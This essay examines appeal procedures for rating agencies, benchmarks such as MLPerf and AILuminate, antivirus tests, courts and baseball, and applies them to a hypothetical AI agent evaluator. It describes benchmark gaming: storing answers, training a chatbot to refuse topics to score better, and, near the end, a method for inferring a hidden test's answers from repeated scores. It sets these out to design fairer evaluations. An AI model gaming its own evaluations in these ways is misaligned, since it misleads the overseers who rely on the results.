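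The United States now has ten registered rating agencies, and the SEC examines each at least once a year. SEC staff check whether an agency follows its own procedures, manages conflicts of interest and handles complaints properly. They do not assess whether a rating is right, and the law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Rowan could report an agency for ignoring its own appeals policy, but it could not ask the SEC for a better rating.

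American agencies also issue a growing number of private ratings, which only the borrower and selected investors can see. Insurance companies often use them to work out how much capital they must hold against an investment. If an agency raised a private rating after a complaint, other investors would see neither an announcement nor the earlier rating.

Rating agencies in the EU must keep their working papers, their emails about ratings and their accounts of each customer's fees for at least five years, and must show them to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) on request. ESMA could use these records to check whether the customers that pay an agency the most also win a larger share of their appeals.

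## How do computing benchmark bodies handle objections from the companies they test?

Computing benchmarks resemble AI evaluations more than credit ratings do, because software runs the test and produces the score. Companies that sell chips, databases and antivirus programs have argued over such scores for decades, often objecting to a competitor's result.

Three organisations have rules for handling objections from the companies they test. MLCommons, a non-profit with members from industry and universities, runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) sets standards for laboratories that test antivirus products. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) oversees speed tests for database systems.

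| Procedure | Who may object | Deadline | Who decides | What happens to a faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, before publication | Any company with results in that round | One week after submission | The companies in the round | Corrected, moved to a looser division or withdrawn |
| MLPerf, after publication | Any MLCommons member | None stated | A committee of MLPerf chairs | Modified or invalidated |
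| AMTSO standard | Companies whose products are tested | Left to the laboratory | The laboratory | Left to the laboratory |
| TPC | Competitors | 60 days after publication | Member companies, advised by a technical board | Withdrawn |

### MLPerf's review by competitors

MLPerf's inference tests measure how quickly a system runs a trained model. The company that built the system runs the test itself. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) explains that MLPerf supplies the data, a script that checks accuracy, and a program called a load generator that sends queries to the system and times the answers. The company uploads its scores, code and logs.

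A company can make a mistake or cheat in its own favour, for example by storing answers. The load generator picks queries at random and sometimes repeats one, so a system that reuses stored answers looks faster than it is. MLPerf bans this and checks for it by running the system once on queries that are all different and once on queries that include repeats. If the second run is significantly faster, the system is probably storing answers.

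Competitors can look for subtler faults by reading the code. Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, every company that submits results must review at least one other company's submission, and may read all of them. Suppose two rival chip makers, Hazel and Birch, submit results on a Friday, and Hazel finds that Birch's code stores answers. Hazel has until the next Friday to file an objection citing the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Birch responds the following Monday, and the review committee decides easy cases that Tuesday and hard ones that Thursday.

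Birch then has until the following Wednesday to submit corrected code or withdraw. If Hazel isn't satisfied with the correction, the committee can accept it anyway, ask Birch to withdraw, or move the result to the "open division", where companies may change the model and scores aren't directly comparable. MLPerf publishes the results 26 days after submission. By comparison, MITRE took 134 days to decide the researcher's appeal against curl.

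The committee includes a representative of every company in the round, plus MLCommons officials. It tries to reach agreement and votes if it can't. Each company has one vote, and officials vote only to break a tie. If no official is able and willing to break it, a random number generator is used.

Hazel and Birch may both vote on Birch's case. MLPerf describes this as balancing interests instead of avoiding conflicts of interest, because every company's competitors also sit on the committee. This argument is reasonable when many companies vote. Fourteen organisations took part in the first inference round, in 2019, so one self-interested vote would seldom have changed the result. In a round with three companies, however, Birch would need only one vote besides its own to win.

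MLPerf also tries to stop companies from using small faults to disqualify competitors. The committee can waive a fault that has no meaningful effect on performance (less than 2 per cent) or on the order of the competitors, as long as the company corrects it in future rounds. A similar rule would let Weir ignore one wrongly marked item, because 187 passes out of 200 would still be a fail, but not the four items that could lift Larch's agent to the pass mark.

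Some companies also face an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the company's machine remotely and checks that the hardware and software match the submission. The auditor then chooses which tests to rerun, and the new results should be within about 2 per cent of the originals. To check for stored answers, the auditor can ask the company to alter the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that runs the altered model will give worse answers at about the same speed, whereas one that returns stored answers may stay accurate.

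Companies submitted more than 600 results in the 2019 round, and MLPerf cleared 595 as valid. Those figures don't show how many objections succeeded, because a company that corrected a fault during the review could still have its result cleared. Individual cases are hard to study because the committee keeps its deliberations and votes confidential, and MLPerf eventually deletes the private repository that holds the objections. This secrecy protects companies' unreleased work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether two companies with the same fault were treated the same, and the committee's decisions set no precedent.

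Objections after publication go to more neutral people. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint, and if they think it has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. The investigator's report must include the accused company's response. Under the rules, this procedure is meant for serious faults, where a correction would reduce performance by more than 5 per cent. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page states that published results are sometimes modified or invalidated, and links to a log of the changes.

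### Antivirus and database tests

In antivirus testing, a laboratory runs the test by exposing each product to malicious files and recording which ones it stops. The company that makes the product is therefore in much the same position as Larch. In May 2018, AMTSO's members adopted a standard that AMTSO presents as a way to make these tests fair and transparent. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions v1.2* (2019) warns that opaque or unfair tests can mislead customers.

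Under the standard, the laboratory notifies companies of a planned test, and they can comment on it in several rounds. According to AMTSO's *Standards Commentary Phase 2 (non-members)*, the last round comes after companies have finished any disputes "permitted by the tester". Companies therefore have a right of reply, but the laboratory decides whether to hear a dispute about its own verdict and how to resolve it. AMTSO has to publish comments only from companies that chose to be "participants" in the test, so a company that boycotts a test has no guarantee that its reply will be published.

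AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* reports that companies disputed 38 files in one test and that the laboratory accepted 25 of the disputes (66 per cent), none of which changed a ranking or an award. All the disputed files did something suspicious, and none was clearly harmless, so the disputes were mostly about how suspicious a file must be to count as malware. AV-Comparatives says that companies sometimes insist that a plainly malicious file is clean, and that it investigates and rejects those claims.

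The TPC relies more on checks before publication. A TPC-certified auditor must approve a database company's result before the company can publish it. The council then lists the result as "in review" for 60 days, during which competitors can challenge it. This status is useful because readers can use the score at once but know that an objection may still come. The council also polices advertising, and in 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 over an advertisement that claimed a faster result than IBM's before Oracle had published one.

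### No published appeal for AILuminate grades

MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. The benchmark sends a chatbot hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of automated graders marks each answer safe or unsafe. MLCommons then compares the chatbot's share of unsafe answers with that of a reference system and gives it one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

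Developers have good reasons to want an appeal. Ghosh and colleagues designed the graders to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so the graders wrongly mark many safe answers as unsafe. The same bias applies to the reference system, which reduces the effect on grades, but a chatbot's margin of error can still span more than one grade. People check only a small share of the answers, and MLCommons chose not to have them check every answer marked unsafe.

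The paper is also inconsistent about how common this mistake is. Its main text describes the graders' rate of false "unsafe" marks as high, but a checklist in its appendix describes it as reliably low. A developer one grade below a competitor would want to know which is right.

MLCommons does not appear to have published a procedure for contesting a grade. Ghosh and colleagues welcome constructive criticism and say the online results may change when issues arise, but they set no deadline and don't say who would decide a developer's objection. The rules for developers are much more specific. For example, a developer must not train its chatbot to refuse whole topics just to score better, and the system it advertises must match the one MLCommons tested. A developer that breaks these rules, even by accident, can be permanently banned.

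A developer can at least look for problems in advance. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page offers a practice test that uses about half of the hidden prompts and the same private graders as the official test. If a developer's official grade is much worse than its practice result, it has evidence that something went wrong. But the developer can't publish the practice result under MLCommons' name, which makes a public rebuttal harder.

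Developers may not be able to avoid the test. MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first results because the public was interested in them, and it wants to cover as many language models on the market as possible.

MLCommons gives chip makers a detailed timetable for objecting to MLPerf results but gives chatbot developers none for AILuminate. This is partly because MLPerf's reviewers can read everything, whereas AILuminate would lose its value if developers could read its prompts. But MLCommons could have a person reread the answers behind a disputed grade without showing the developer any prompts.

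### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

If a company and a testing body have no agreed procedure for disputes, the company may ask a court to block the release of the results. The security company CrowdStrike tried this in February 2017, when the testing laboratory NSS Labs was about to present a report on CrowdStrike's Falcon software at a large industry conference.

*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, recounts that CrowdStrike had hired NSS in April 2016 to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike considered the first test inaccurate, so NSS ran a second round to fix the faults. While they were discussing a third, NSS announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS got the software through one of CrowdStrike's customers.

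CrowdStrike sued NSS four days before the conference. It argued that its contract with NSS ruled out a public test, that NSS had obtained Falcon improperly and taken trade secrets, and that an inaccurate report would damage its reputation and sales. It asked the court to bar NSS from using CrowdStrike's software in any public test and from publishing anything about CrowdStrike.

NSS replied that it had used nothing from the private tests. It also argued that no testing business could survive if any company that disliked its methods could block a report. NSS pointed out that the report revealed only how well Falcon stood up to threats, not how it detected them.

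The court refused to stop publication. It was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information, and it found no trade secrets in the report. NSS might have failed to return or destroy CrowdStrike's software, as CrowdStrike alleged, but money could compensate for that later. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them in public, and customers would learn from the exchange how far to trust NSS. The court also thought a delay would hurt NSS more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, because security products change quickly and customers don't want reports on old ones.

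NSS then published its report. It ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. The comparison cost $2,500. A competitor that came third issued a press release about its "recommended" rating.

The court had to rule within days on whether to stop the report. It described the data as "likely true" but did not decide whether the test was accurate. In May 2019 the companies settled, and NSS retracted the result. NSS acknowledged that its testing of Falcon was incomplete, that it had not properly configured the product to block attacks, and that the results were inaccurate.

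The court was still right to refuse such a broad ban, since a judge can't establish in a weekend whether an antivirus test is sound. But it put too much trust in public rebuttal. CrowdStrike could deny the result, but only NSS could withdraw it, and NSS took more than two years to do so. If the products change as fast as the court said, few customers can still have cared about the correction by then.

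An engineer with access to the test machine could probably have found out in an afternoon whether NSS had switched on Falcon's protection. CrowdStrike shares some of the blame for the delay, because a company that refuses to take part in a test gives up its best chance to check the settings.

### The antitrust suit

In September 2018, while that dispute was still open, NSS sued AMTSO and three antivirus companies, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It accused them of conspiring to control testing by refusing to deal with laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's new standard. NSS said it was protecting independent tests and the customers who rely on them. CrowdStrike called the suit baseless and accused NSS of running a pay-to-play business. AMTSO denied the allegations and said its standard was voluntary and a way to make tests fair.

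The suit was dismissed and NSS closed shortly afterwards, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. Surf Wiki also says that some testers had objected to the large number of security companies among AMTSO's members, and that a few had left the organisation, at least temporarily.

The dismissal does not show that NSS's general worry was unfounded. Giving companies notice and a chance to comment can improve a test. But if the companies jointly refuse to work with any laboratory that declines those terms, the standard is in effect mandatory. The same could happen in AI, where evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. If the leading developers all agreed to admit only evaluators that accepted a particular dispute procedure, they would in effect set the rules for their own tests.

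### What competitors will and won't find

A major advantage of review by competitors is that it finds wrongful passes. A company that sells a rival email agent would have a strong motive to point out any leaks that Weir's grader had missed. MLPerf's review relies mostly on that motive. Review by competitors also partly offsets the bias that arises when only the company with the bad result can appeal.

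Competition can also lead companies to file weak objections. MLPerf requires an objector to cite a specific rule and specific lines of code, which makes it harder to object just because a competitor did well. A company that doubts its objection can remove its name, and MLPerf closes any objection that no company still supports at the filing deadline.

Competitors can also go easy on each other. MLPerf assigns its compulsory reviews in pairs, so Hazel and Birch may have to review each other, and both might prefer not to raise objections. Any other company can still read the code and object, which makes such a deal risky when many companies take part. The deal would be less risky in a field with only three or four leading developers.

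Competitors have no reason to report a fault that helps them all equally. If a speed test overstates the speed of every chip, all the chip makers can advertise higher numbers. A safety test that misses the same kind of dangerous answer from every chatbot would likewise benefit all their developers, and a committee of those developers would have little reason to correct it.

Outsiders have some say over which tests MLPerf adopts, because an advisory board usually has to approve each new benchmark and working groups seek opinions from people who don't submit results. But hardware buyers have no vote when the committee rules on an objection.

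## When does an appeal make verdicts more accurate?

Borrowers, software makers and antivirus companies open disputes because they think they know something the evaluator missed. The economist Steven Shavell based a general argument for appeals on that idea in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He argued that a state can reduce court mistakes more cheaply through appeals than by spending more on every trial, because the losing party often knows whether the court got its case wrong. If the parties who appeal are mainly those who were wrongly judged, the higher court has to re-examine only a small set of cases, in which mistakes are common.

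Weir, the evaluator that failed Larch's email agent, ran 600 trials on it. If Weir tested 1,000 agents this way and wanted people to check every grade, they would have to read 600,000 transcripts. They would have far less to read if Weir waited for developers to point out the transcripts that the grader misread.

This works only if developers with bad cases don't appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) sets out how to deter them by adjusting the cost of appealing. Suppose a reversal is worth £50,000 to Larch, and an appeal panel overturns 80 per cent of wrongful fails and 10 per cent of correct ones. An appeal is then worth £40,000 on average to Larch if it deserved to pass, but only £5,000 if it deserved to fail. If the total cost of appealing is between those two figures, Larch will gain from an appeal only if it deserved to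 pass. If preparing an appeal costs £3,000, the panel can add a fee of £10,000 to bring the total into that range. If it costs £60,000, the panel can offer a subsidy of £30,000.

However, no single amount suits every developer. Ignoring other costs, a £10,000 fee deters weak appeals without deterring good ones only when a reversal is worth between £12,500 and £100,000. A smaller company with a good case wouldn't appeal, while a company like Alder, with millions at stake, would appeal even with a weak case. A £10,000 deposit, refunded to winners, is better for small companies because it works when a reversal is worth between £2,500 and £90,000, but it wouldn't deter Alder either. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) favours fees and outcome-based payments in principle but sees substantial obstacles in practice, partly because courts lack the information to set them. Weir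 wouldn't know what a reversal was worth to each developer either.

Edward Schwartz questioned the theory in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. If only wrongly judged parties appealed, he argued, judges could infer from the appeal itself that the first court was wrong, and reverse every case without studying it. But then people with bad cases would appeal too, and an appeal would no longer indicate an error. Shavell replied that appeal judges decide on what happened at the trial, and that citing the mere existence of an appeal as a reason to reverse would look improper. An AI appeal panel would likewise have to read the transcripts, even if developers seldom appealed without good reason.

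### Counting mistakes in both directions

An appeal panel can correct a wrong verdict, but it can also overturn a correct fail, which puts an unsafe system on the market with a favourable verdict. In Shavell's 2010 model, every reversal counts as a benefit because reversals tend to correct errors. Whether appeals help overall depends on four pairs of quantities.

| | Wrongful fails | Correct fails |
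|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts | W | R |
| Share that developers appeal | a | b |
| Chance that the panel overturns an appealed verdict | q | e |
| Harm at stake in each | c, the cost of a wrongful fail | d, the cost of a wrongful pass |

Appeals against fails reduce total harm if

W·a·q·c > R·b·e·d

The left side is the number of wrongful fails the panel corrects, multiplied by the harm each was doing. The right side is the number of correct fails it turns into wrongful passes, multiplied by the harm each will do.

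Suppose Weir tests 1,000 agents, of which 200 are unsafe. It correctly fails 160 of the unsafe agents but makes 120 errors by passing the other 40 and failing 80 safe ones.

If 90 per cent of the wrongly failed developers appeal and 30 per cent of the rightly failed ones do, the panel hears 72 good cases and 48 bad ones. With q at 0.8 and e at 0.1, it corrects 57.6 wrongful fails on average and creates 4.8 wrongful passes. Total errors fall from 120 to 67.2, but wrongful passes rise from 40 to 44.8.

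Suppose all 240 failed developers appeal, and the busier panel wrongly overturns 20 per cent of correct fails. The panel then corrects 64 wrongful fails and creates 32 wrongful passes. Total errors still fall, to 88, but 72 unsafe agents have now passed.

Counting errors treats a lost sale and a leaked address as equally bad. If a wrongful fail causes one unit of harm and a wrongful pass causes ten, the original verdicts cause 480 units of harm (80 from wrongful fails and 400 from wrongful passes). The selective appeals reduce harm by 2 per cent, to 470.4 units. When everyone appeals, harm rises to 736 units.

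Selective appeals stop being worthwhile once a wrongful pass is 12 times as harmful as a wrongful fail, and universal appeals once it is twice as harmful. The two mistakes might be about equally harmful in a public ranking of chatbots' writing style, so either system would help. In a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a wrongful pass could be thousands of times as harmful as a wrongful fail, so appeals would be worthwhile only if the panel made almost no mistakes in the developer's favour.

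Whether appeals reduce harm also depends heavily on developers knowing whether they deserved to fail. With the more reliable panel and the ten-to-one ratio, appeals increase harm unless a wrongly failed developer is at least 2.5 times as likely to appeal as a rightly failed one. In the selective example, it is three times as likely. If developers can't tell which group they are in and half of each group appeals, errors fall to 96 but harm rises to 528. A developer that sees only its score on a held-out test, whose items the evaluator keeps secret, has little way to tell which group it is in.

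### What an overturn rate can't reveal

The table adds one more case, in which everyone appeals and the panel decides by tossing a coin.

| Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrongful fails left | Wrongful passes | All errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | 40 | 120 | 480 |
| Mostly by deserving developers | 52% | 22.4 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 470.4 |
| By half of each group | 33% | 48 | 48 | 96 | 528 |
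| By everyone, with a less reliable panel | 40% | 16 | 72 | 88 | 736 |
| By everyone, with a coin toss | 50% | 40 | 120 | 160 | 1,240 |

The selective system overturns 52 per cent of the verdicts it reviews and nearly halves the number of errors. The coin toss overturns 50 per cent and increases the number of errors by a third. A high overturn rate therefore does not prove that appeals make verdicts more accurate.

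It also does not prove that the original verdicts were bad. All five rows start from the same test, which was wrong about a third of its fails and 12 per cent of its verdicts overall. The rate of 52 per cent is higher than either figure because most of the developers who appealed had good cases.

Low success rates are just as ambiguous. About three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail, which could reflect careful trial courts or deferential appeal judges. Shavell links the failures to a third cause: appellants don't pay the full cost of an appeal, part of which falls on their opponents and the courts. No success rate covers the verdicts that nobody contested. For the same reason, the small number of disputed CVE records can't show that the rest are sound.

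An evaluator could measure the accuracy of its verdicts by rechecking a random sample of them, whether or not anyone had appealed. If Weir asked independent experts to carefully redo a random 60 of its 240 fails, they should find about 20 wrongful ones. Rechecking a sample of passes would reveal unsafe agents that no developer would report, and rechecking a sample of decided appeals would give estimates of q and e. This would cost money, and experts would still disagree about some agents.

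### A cheap look before a full appeal

Screening appeals can reduce the damage from weak ones. Shavell gives an example in which a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review shows whether the appeal has a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of success.

If a case starts with a 15 per cent chance of success, a full appeal is worth $37,500 on average, far less than it costs. The preliminary review isn't worth its cost either, because it has only about a 6 per cent chance of a favourable result. At a starting chance of 25 per cent, that figure rises to nearly 19 per cent, and the review just covers its cost. By the same arithmetic, cases that start below about 23 per cent should go no further, those between 23 and 69 per cent should go to the preliminary review, and stronger ones should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell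 would let the appellant choose the route, because only the appellant knows the starting chance.

Weir could spend an hour reading Larch's four disputed transcripts before anyone reruns 600 trials. Suppose every failed developer appeals, and a first reading like this lets through 95 per cent of the good cases but only a quarter of the bad ones. If the less reliable panel then hears the appeals that get through, there are 67.2 errors instead of 88, and harm is 499.2 instead of 736. This is a large improvement, but still slightly worse than allowing no appeals.

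### Baseball's capped challenges

Baseball is a rare case of a real appeals system with a separate measure of who was right. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crossed a zone above home plate and a ball if it missed. Strikes help the pitcher's team and balls help the batter's. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting the batter, catcher or pitcher challenge a call immediately. A camera system then gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

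Players made 10,557 challenges that season and won 5,686, or 54 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59 per cent of theirs, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent.

The cameras also track the pitches that nobody challenged, so researchers can see which wrong calls went uncorrected. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, valued each wrong call by how many runs correcting it would be worth on average. In 983 games from the second half of the season, correcting every damaging mistake would have been worth 1.347 runs per game. The players' challenges recovered 0.452 runs per game, about a third of that.

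The researchers then calculated which calls players should have challenged, using a rule that resembles Shavell's price. A team pays nothing for a failed challenge, but it loses a challenge it may need later. Early in a game, one of a team's two challenges is worth about 0.09 runs. The batter Starling Marte let a third strike stand with two runners on base, when a reversal would have been worth 0.782 runs. A challenge there was worth making if it had at least a 10.3 per cent chance of success (0.090 ÷ (0.090 + 0.782)). Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty, but a reversal there was worth only 0.032 runs, so he needed to be at least 72.6 per cent sure for the challenge to be worth making.

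Teams following this rule would have made 6.14 challenges per game instead of 4.59 and recovered 18.5 per cent more value, but their overturn rate would have fallen from 54.7 to 43.8 per cent. These figures assume the same pitches would have been thrown, although a corrected call could have changed the rest of the game. They also depend on a model of how well players can see the ball. Still, they are good evidence that a team, or an appeals system, can correct more errors by allowing more challenges, even if a smaller share of them succeed.

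They also show that even the improved rule recovers only about 40 per cent of the available value, because players still misjudge pitches and run out of challenges. Most of the damage from wrong calls therefore remains even when the appeal is immediate and the ruling is almost always right.

That near-perfect ruling is the main reason for caution about applying the result to AI. In the harm condition, *q* is close to one and *e* is close to zero, so baseball provides evidence about who appeals but almost none about how well a panel of experts would decide. Players also watch the same pitch as the umpire, whereas a developer may never see the test item. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that players seemed to rely more on what they could immediately see than on the exact shape of the zone, and left many wrong calls unchallenged.

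The cap itself would be easier to carry over to AI evaluations. Weir could let each developer dispute individual grades until that developer had lost two disputes. Larch needs all four of its disputed items re-marked to reach the pass mark, so it would have good reason to contest those four and ignore the weaker complaints among its 14 failures. Unlike a fee, the cap would burden Larch and Alder equally. But it would suit objections about single transcripts better than a complaint that the whole test was badly designed, because a developer might need to make that complaint only once.

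### Rebuttals in machine-learning peer review

At machine-learning conferences, researchers score submitted papers, the authors reply, and the same reviewers may then change their scores. This is a reconsideration that requires little from authors beyond their time, so it lacks the separate decider and the price for appealing that Shavell relied on.

In peer review, few decisions change after authors reply to their reviewers. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) collects figures from several conferences. At ACL 2018, a conference on language processing, 13 per cent of scores changed after the authors replied. Those changes affected 26.9 per cent of papers but probably changed the decision on only 6.6 per cent. At a security conference that allowed no replies, about 20 per cent of experienced authors and 30 per cent of less experienced ones thought they could have changed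 the reviewers' minds. The two conferences aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many authors who feel wronged would fail to persuade their reviewers. Losing parties may be worse judges of their own cases than Shavell assumed.

When scores do change, the authors' arguments are only part of the reason. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied more than 4,000 reviews and 1,200 author responses from ACL 2018. The responses had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. They call this conformity bias. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports similar convergence at ICLR, where disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10 per cent after rebuttals. Scores converged most on the best papers and hardly at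 all on low-scoring ones.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right, since the one reviewer who gave a low score may be the one who found the flaw. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) comes closer to measuring whether rebuttals help the right papers. Authors ranked their own submissions, and the papers they ranked first were more likely to gain points during the rebuttal period. The replies about those papers were not significantly longer or more numerous than the replies about the papers ranked last, so the gains weren't simply due to authors arguing more. An author's opinion is a weak measure of a paper's quality, but it reflects information that reviewers lack, and this result suggests that some of that information reached them.

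Peer review is a reasonable guide to disputes about method, where a reviewer has to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. It is less useful for factual disputes about AI evaluations, because a log can show that a tool crashed and there is no such proof that a paper deserved a 7. In either kind of dispute, reviewers could be swayed by grades they have already seen, so the members of a panel rereading Larch's transcripts should write down their own grades before seeing Weir's or one another's.

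### How the prospect of an appeal changes the first verdict

The worked example assumes that Weir tests the same way whether or not developers can appeal. But Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the threat of an appeal improves the first decision. Judges who expect bad rulings to be appealed will avoid making them, so the appeals system can provide much of its benefit while hearing few cases.

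Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, argue that the effect of appeals depends on what the first judge cares about. In their model, a judge who dislikes being overturned works harder once appeals exist, but one who mainly wants the final outcome to be right may work less hard, because the appeals court will catch most mistakes.

Suppose a Weir tester feels 10 units of regret over an error that stands and 4 units of embarrassment over one that an appeal corrects. If appeals correct 80 per cent of errors, the tester's average discomfort per error is 5.2 units (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4), compared with 10 without appeals, and the tester has less reason to be careful. If a correction instead causes 15 units of embarrassment, the average rises to 14, and the tester has more reason to be careful. In the full model, verdicts also affect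 how many people commit crimes, and appeals could make verdicts more or less accurate overall.

Weir could make being overturned more embarrassing for testers by publishing every reversal. But if only developers can appeal, only fails can be overturned, so a tester who fears embarrassment can avoid it by passing borderline agents. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) uses a formal model to show how a similar problem can arise in court, where an unbiased judge who strongly dislikes being reversed ends up favouring the side with more resources when the loser can appeal. AI developers usually have far more resources than the people their products might harm.

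A small shift of this kind would cancel the benefit of the selective appeals in the worked example. Those appeals reduced harm by 9.6 units, and a wrongful pass adds ten. If fear of reversal led Weir to pass just one of the 160 unsafe agents it would otherwise have failed, total harm would be back at 480.

There is some evidence from sport that reviews change first decisions unevenly. Lee and colleagues describe a tennis study by Almog and others, which found that line judges made fewer mistakes on close calls after the Hawk-Eye camera system arrived, but also became more inclined to call balls in. In the study's model, this shift comes from the psychological discomfort of being overruled.

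In baseball, Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls near the edge of a fixed reference zone. Between 2015 and 2025, when the most common type of fastball narrowly missed the zone, umpires called it a strike 41.9 per cent of the time. In 2026 they did so 25 per cent of the time. The opposite mistake, calling a ball when the fastball was inside the zone, stayed at about 15 per cent, and for one slower pitch it became more common. The league changed its definition of the strike zone in the same year, so the challenges may not have caused these changes. After a call was reversed, umpires tended to adjust their calls at that edge of the zone, but the effect had largely disappeared by their next game. An evaluator that wants its graders to learn from reversed verdicts would probably have to rewrite the marking guide instead of relying on them to remember.

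### Letting outsiders challenge a pass

Appeals in baseball avoid the one-sidedness of most appeals because every call hurts one of the two teams. The catcher can object to a pitch wrongly called a ball as easily as the batter can object to one wrongly called a strike. A wrongful pass in an AI evaluation also hurts people, such as customers, and an evaluator could let them challenge favourable verdicts, as MLPerf lets competitors do.

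Among Weir's 1,000 agents, 470.4 units of harm remain when mostly deserving developers appeal. Suppose outsiders also challenge half of the 40 original wrongful passes and 5 per cent of the 720 correct ones. If the panel overturns 80 per cent of the challenged wrongful passes and 10 per cent of the challenged correct ones, it removes 16 wrongful passes and adds 3.6 wrongful fails. Harm falls to 314, a far larger reduction than the developers' own appeals produced.

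Letting outsiders challenge passes can reduce harm even if they are not very good at spotting errors. If they challenge only one in ten of the wrongful passes, and the same 5 per cent of correct ones, the panel rejects 83 per cent of their challenges and the total number of errors rises slightly, from 67.2 to 67.6. Harm still falls, to 442, because a wrongful pass does much more harm than a wrongful fail. But this calculation leaves out the cost of hearing the challenges, and competitors might file some of them just to cause trouble.

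Evidence from outsiders is harder to use. A woman whose address Larch's agent gave to a stranger knows about one leak. Weir allows up to ten failed items in 200, so one leak doesn't prove that a pass was wrong, but it could show that the test never covered the trick the stranger used. Weir could sensibly respond by writing 20 or 30 new items around that trick, testing the same version again, and changing the verdict only if the new results justified it. Outsiders can gather such evidence about a product on sale, but seldom about a model that its developer hasn't released.

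They also have little reason to appeal. A reversal could be worth £50,000 to Larch, but it might be worth nothing to the woman, who has already lost her privacy. In his 1996 reply, Shavell recommends a subsidy when an appeal costs more than it is worth to the person who should bring it. Suppose preparing a challenge takes £500 worth of effort, and the panel pays a reward only to those who succeed. With the same chances of success as before, any reward between £625 and £5,000 would attract people who know that a pass is wrong and deter those who know it is right. This is in effect a bug bounty on verdicts, except that the panel decides who gets paid, instead of the company whose product is at fault.

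Developers could object that they would never be safe from another challenge. As Chopard and colleagues note, American prosecutors can't appeal against an acquittal, while in France either side has been able to appeal in serious criminal cases since 2001. The American rule protects people from a state that could prosecute them again and again. Software doesn't need that protection, but its developer needs a verdict that customers can rely on for a reasonable time. Weir could provide this by requiring new evidence for each challenge, combining complaints about the same fault into one case, and keeping the pass in force, marked as contested, until the retest is finished.

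## How can developers use disputes to game an evaluation?

A developer can gain from a dispute even when it knows the verdict is right. Weir's answers might reveal to Larch what is in the secret test, a rerun might produce a luckier score, and a slow procedure might keep customers from seeing the "Fail" label for months. These gains undermine the assumption that most developers who appeal will have a good case.

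### Learning the test from the answers

Every answer to an objection reveals something about a held-out test. If Larch claims that item 17 is unfair and Weir explains why it isn't, Larch learns what item 17 contains and how to pass it. Overall scores also reveal information if a developer can get enough of them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on prediction contests, where entrants submit answers and the organiser keeps the correct ones secret. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 200 lists of random guesses, sees the score of each, and keeps those that score 50 per cent or better. About half do so by luck, and they average just under 53 per cent. On any one question, each kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the attacker combines them by majority vote. The combined list should score about 71 per cent,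 even though the attacker hasn't read any of the questions. On new questions it would score 50 per cent. In general, the false gain grows with √(k/n), where *k* is the number of scored submissions and *n* the number of questions.

Under the Ladder, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random lists seldom clear the margin, and each success raises the score the next list must beat, so the attacker learns little from most submissions. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, publishing every score badly inflated the attacker's result, while the Ladder inflated it only slightly. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest, and the ranking barely changed. Honest entrants would therefore have lost little, though that contest had shown few signs of inflated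 scores.

Weir could apply the same principle by telling Larch only whether its objections, taken together, change the verdict. But Larch would then get no reasons and couldn't tell whether anyone had read its evidence.

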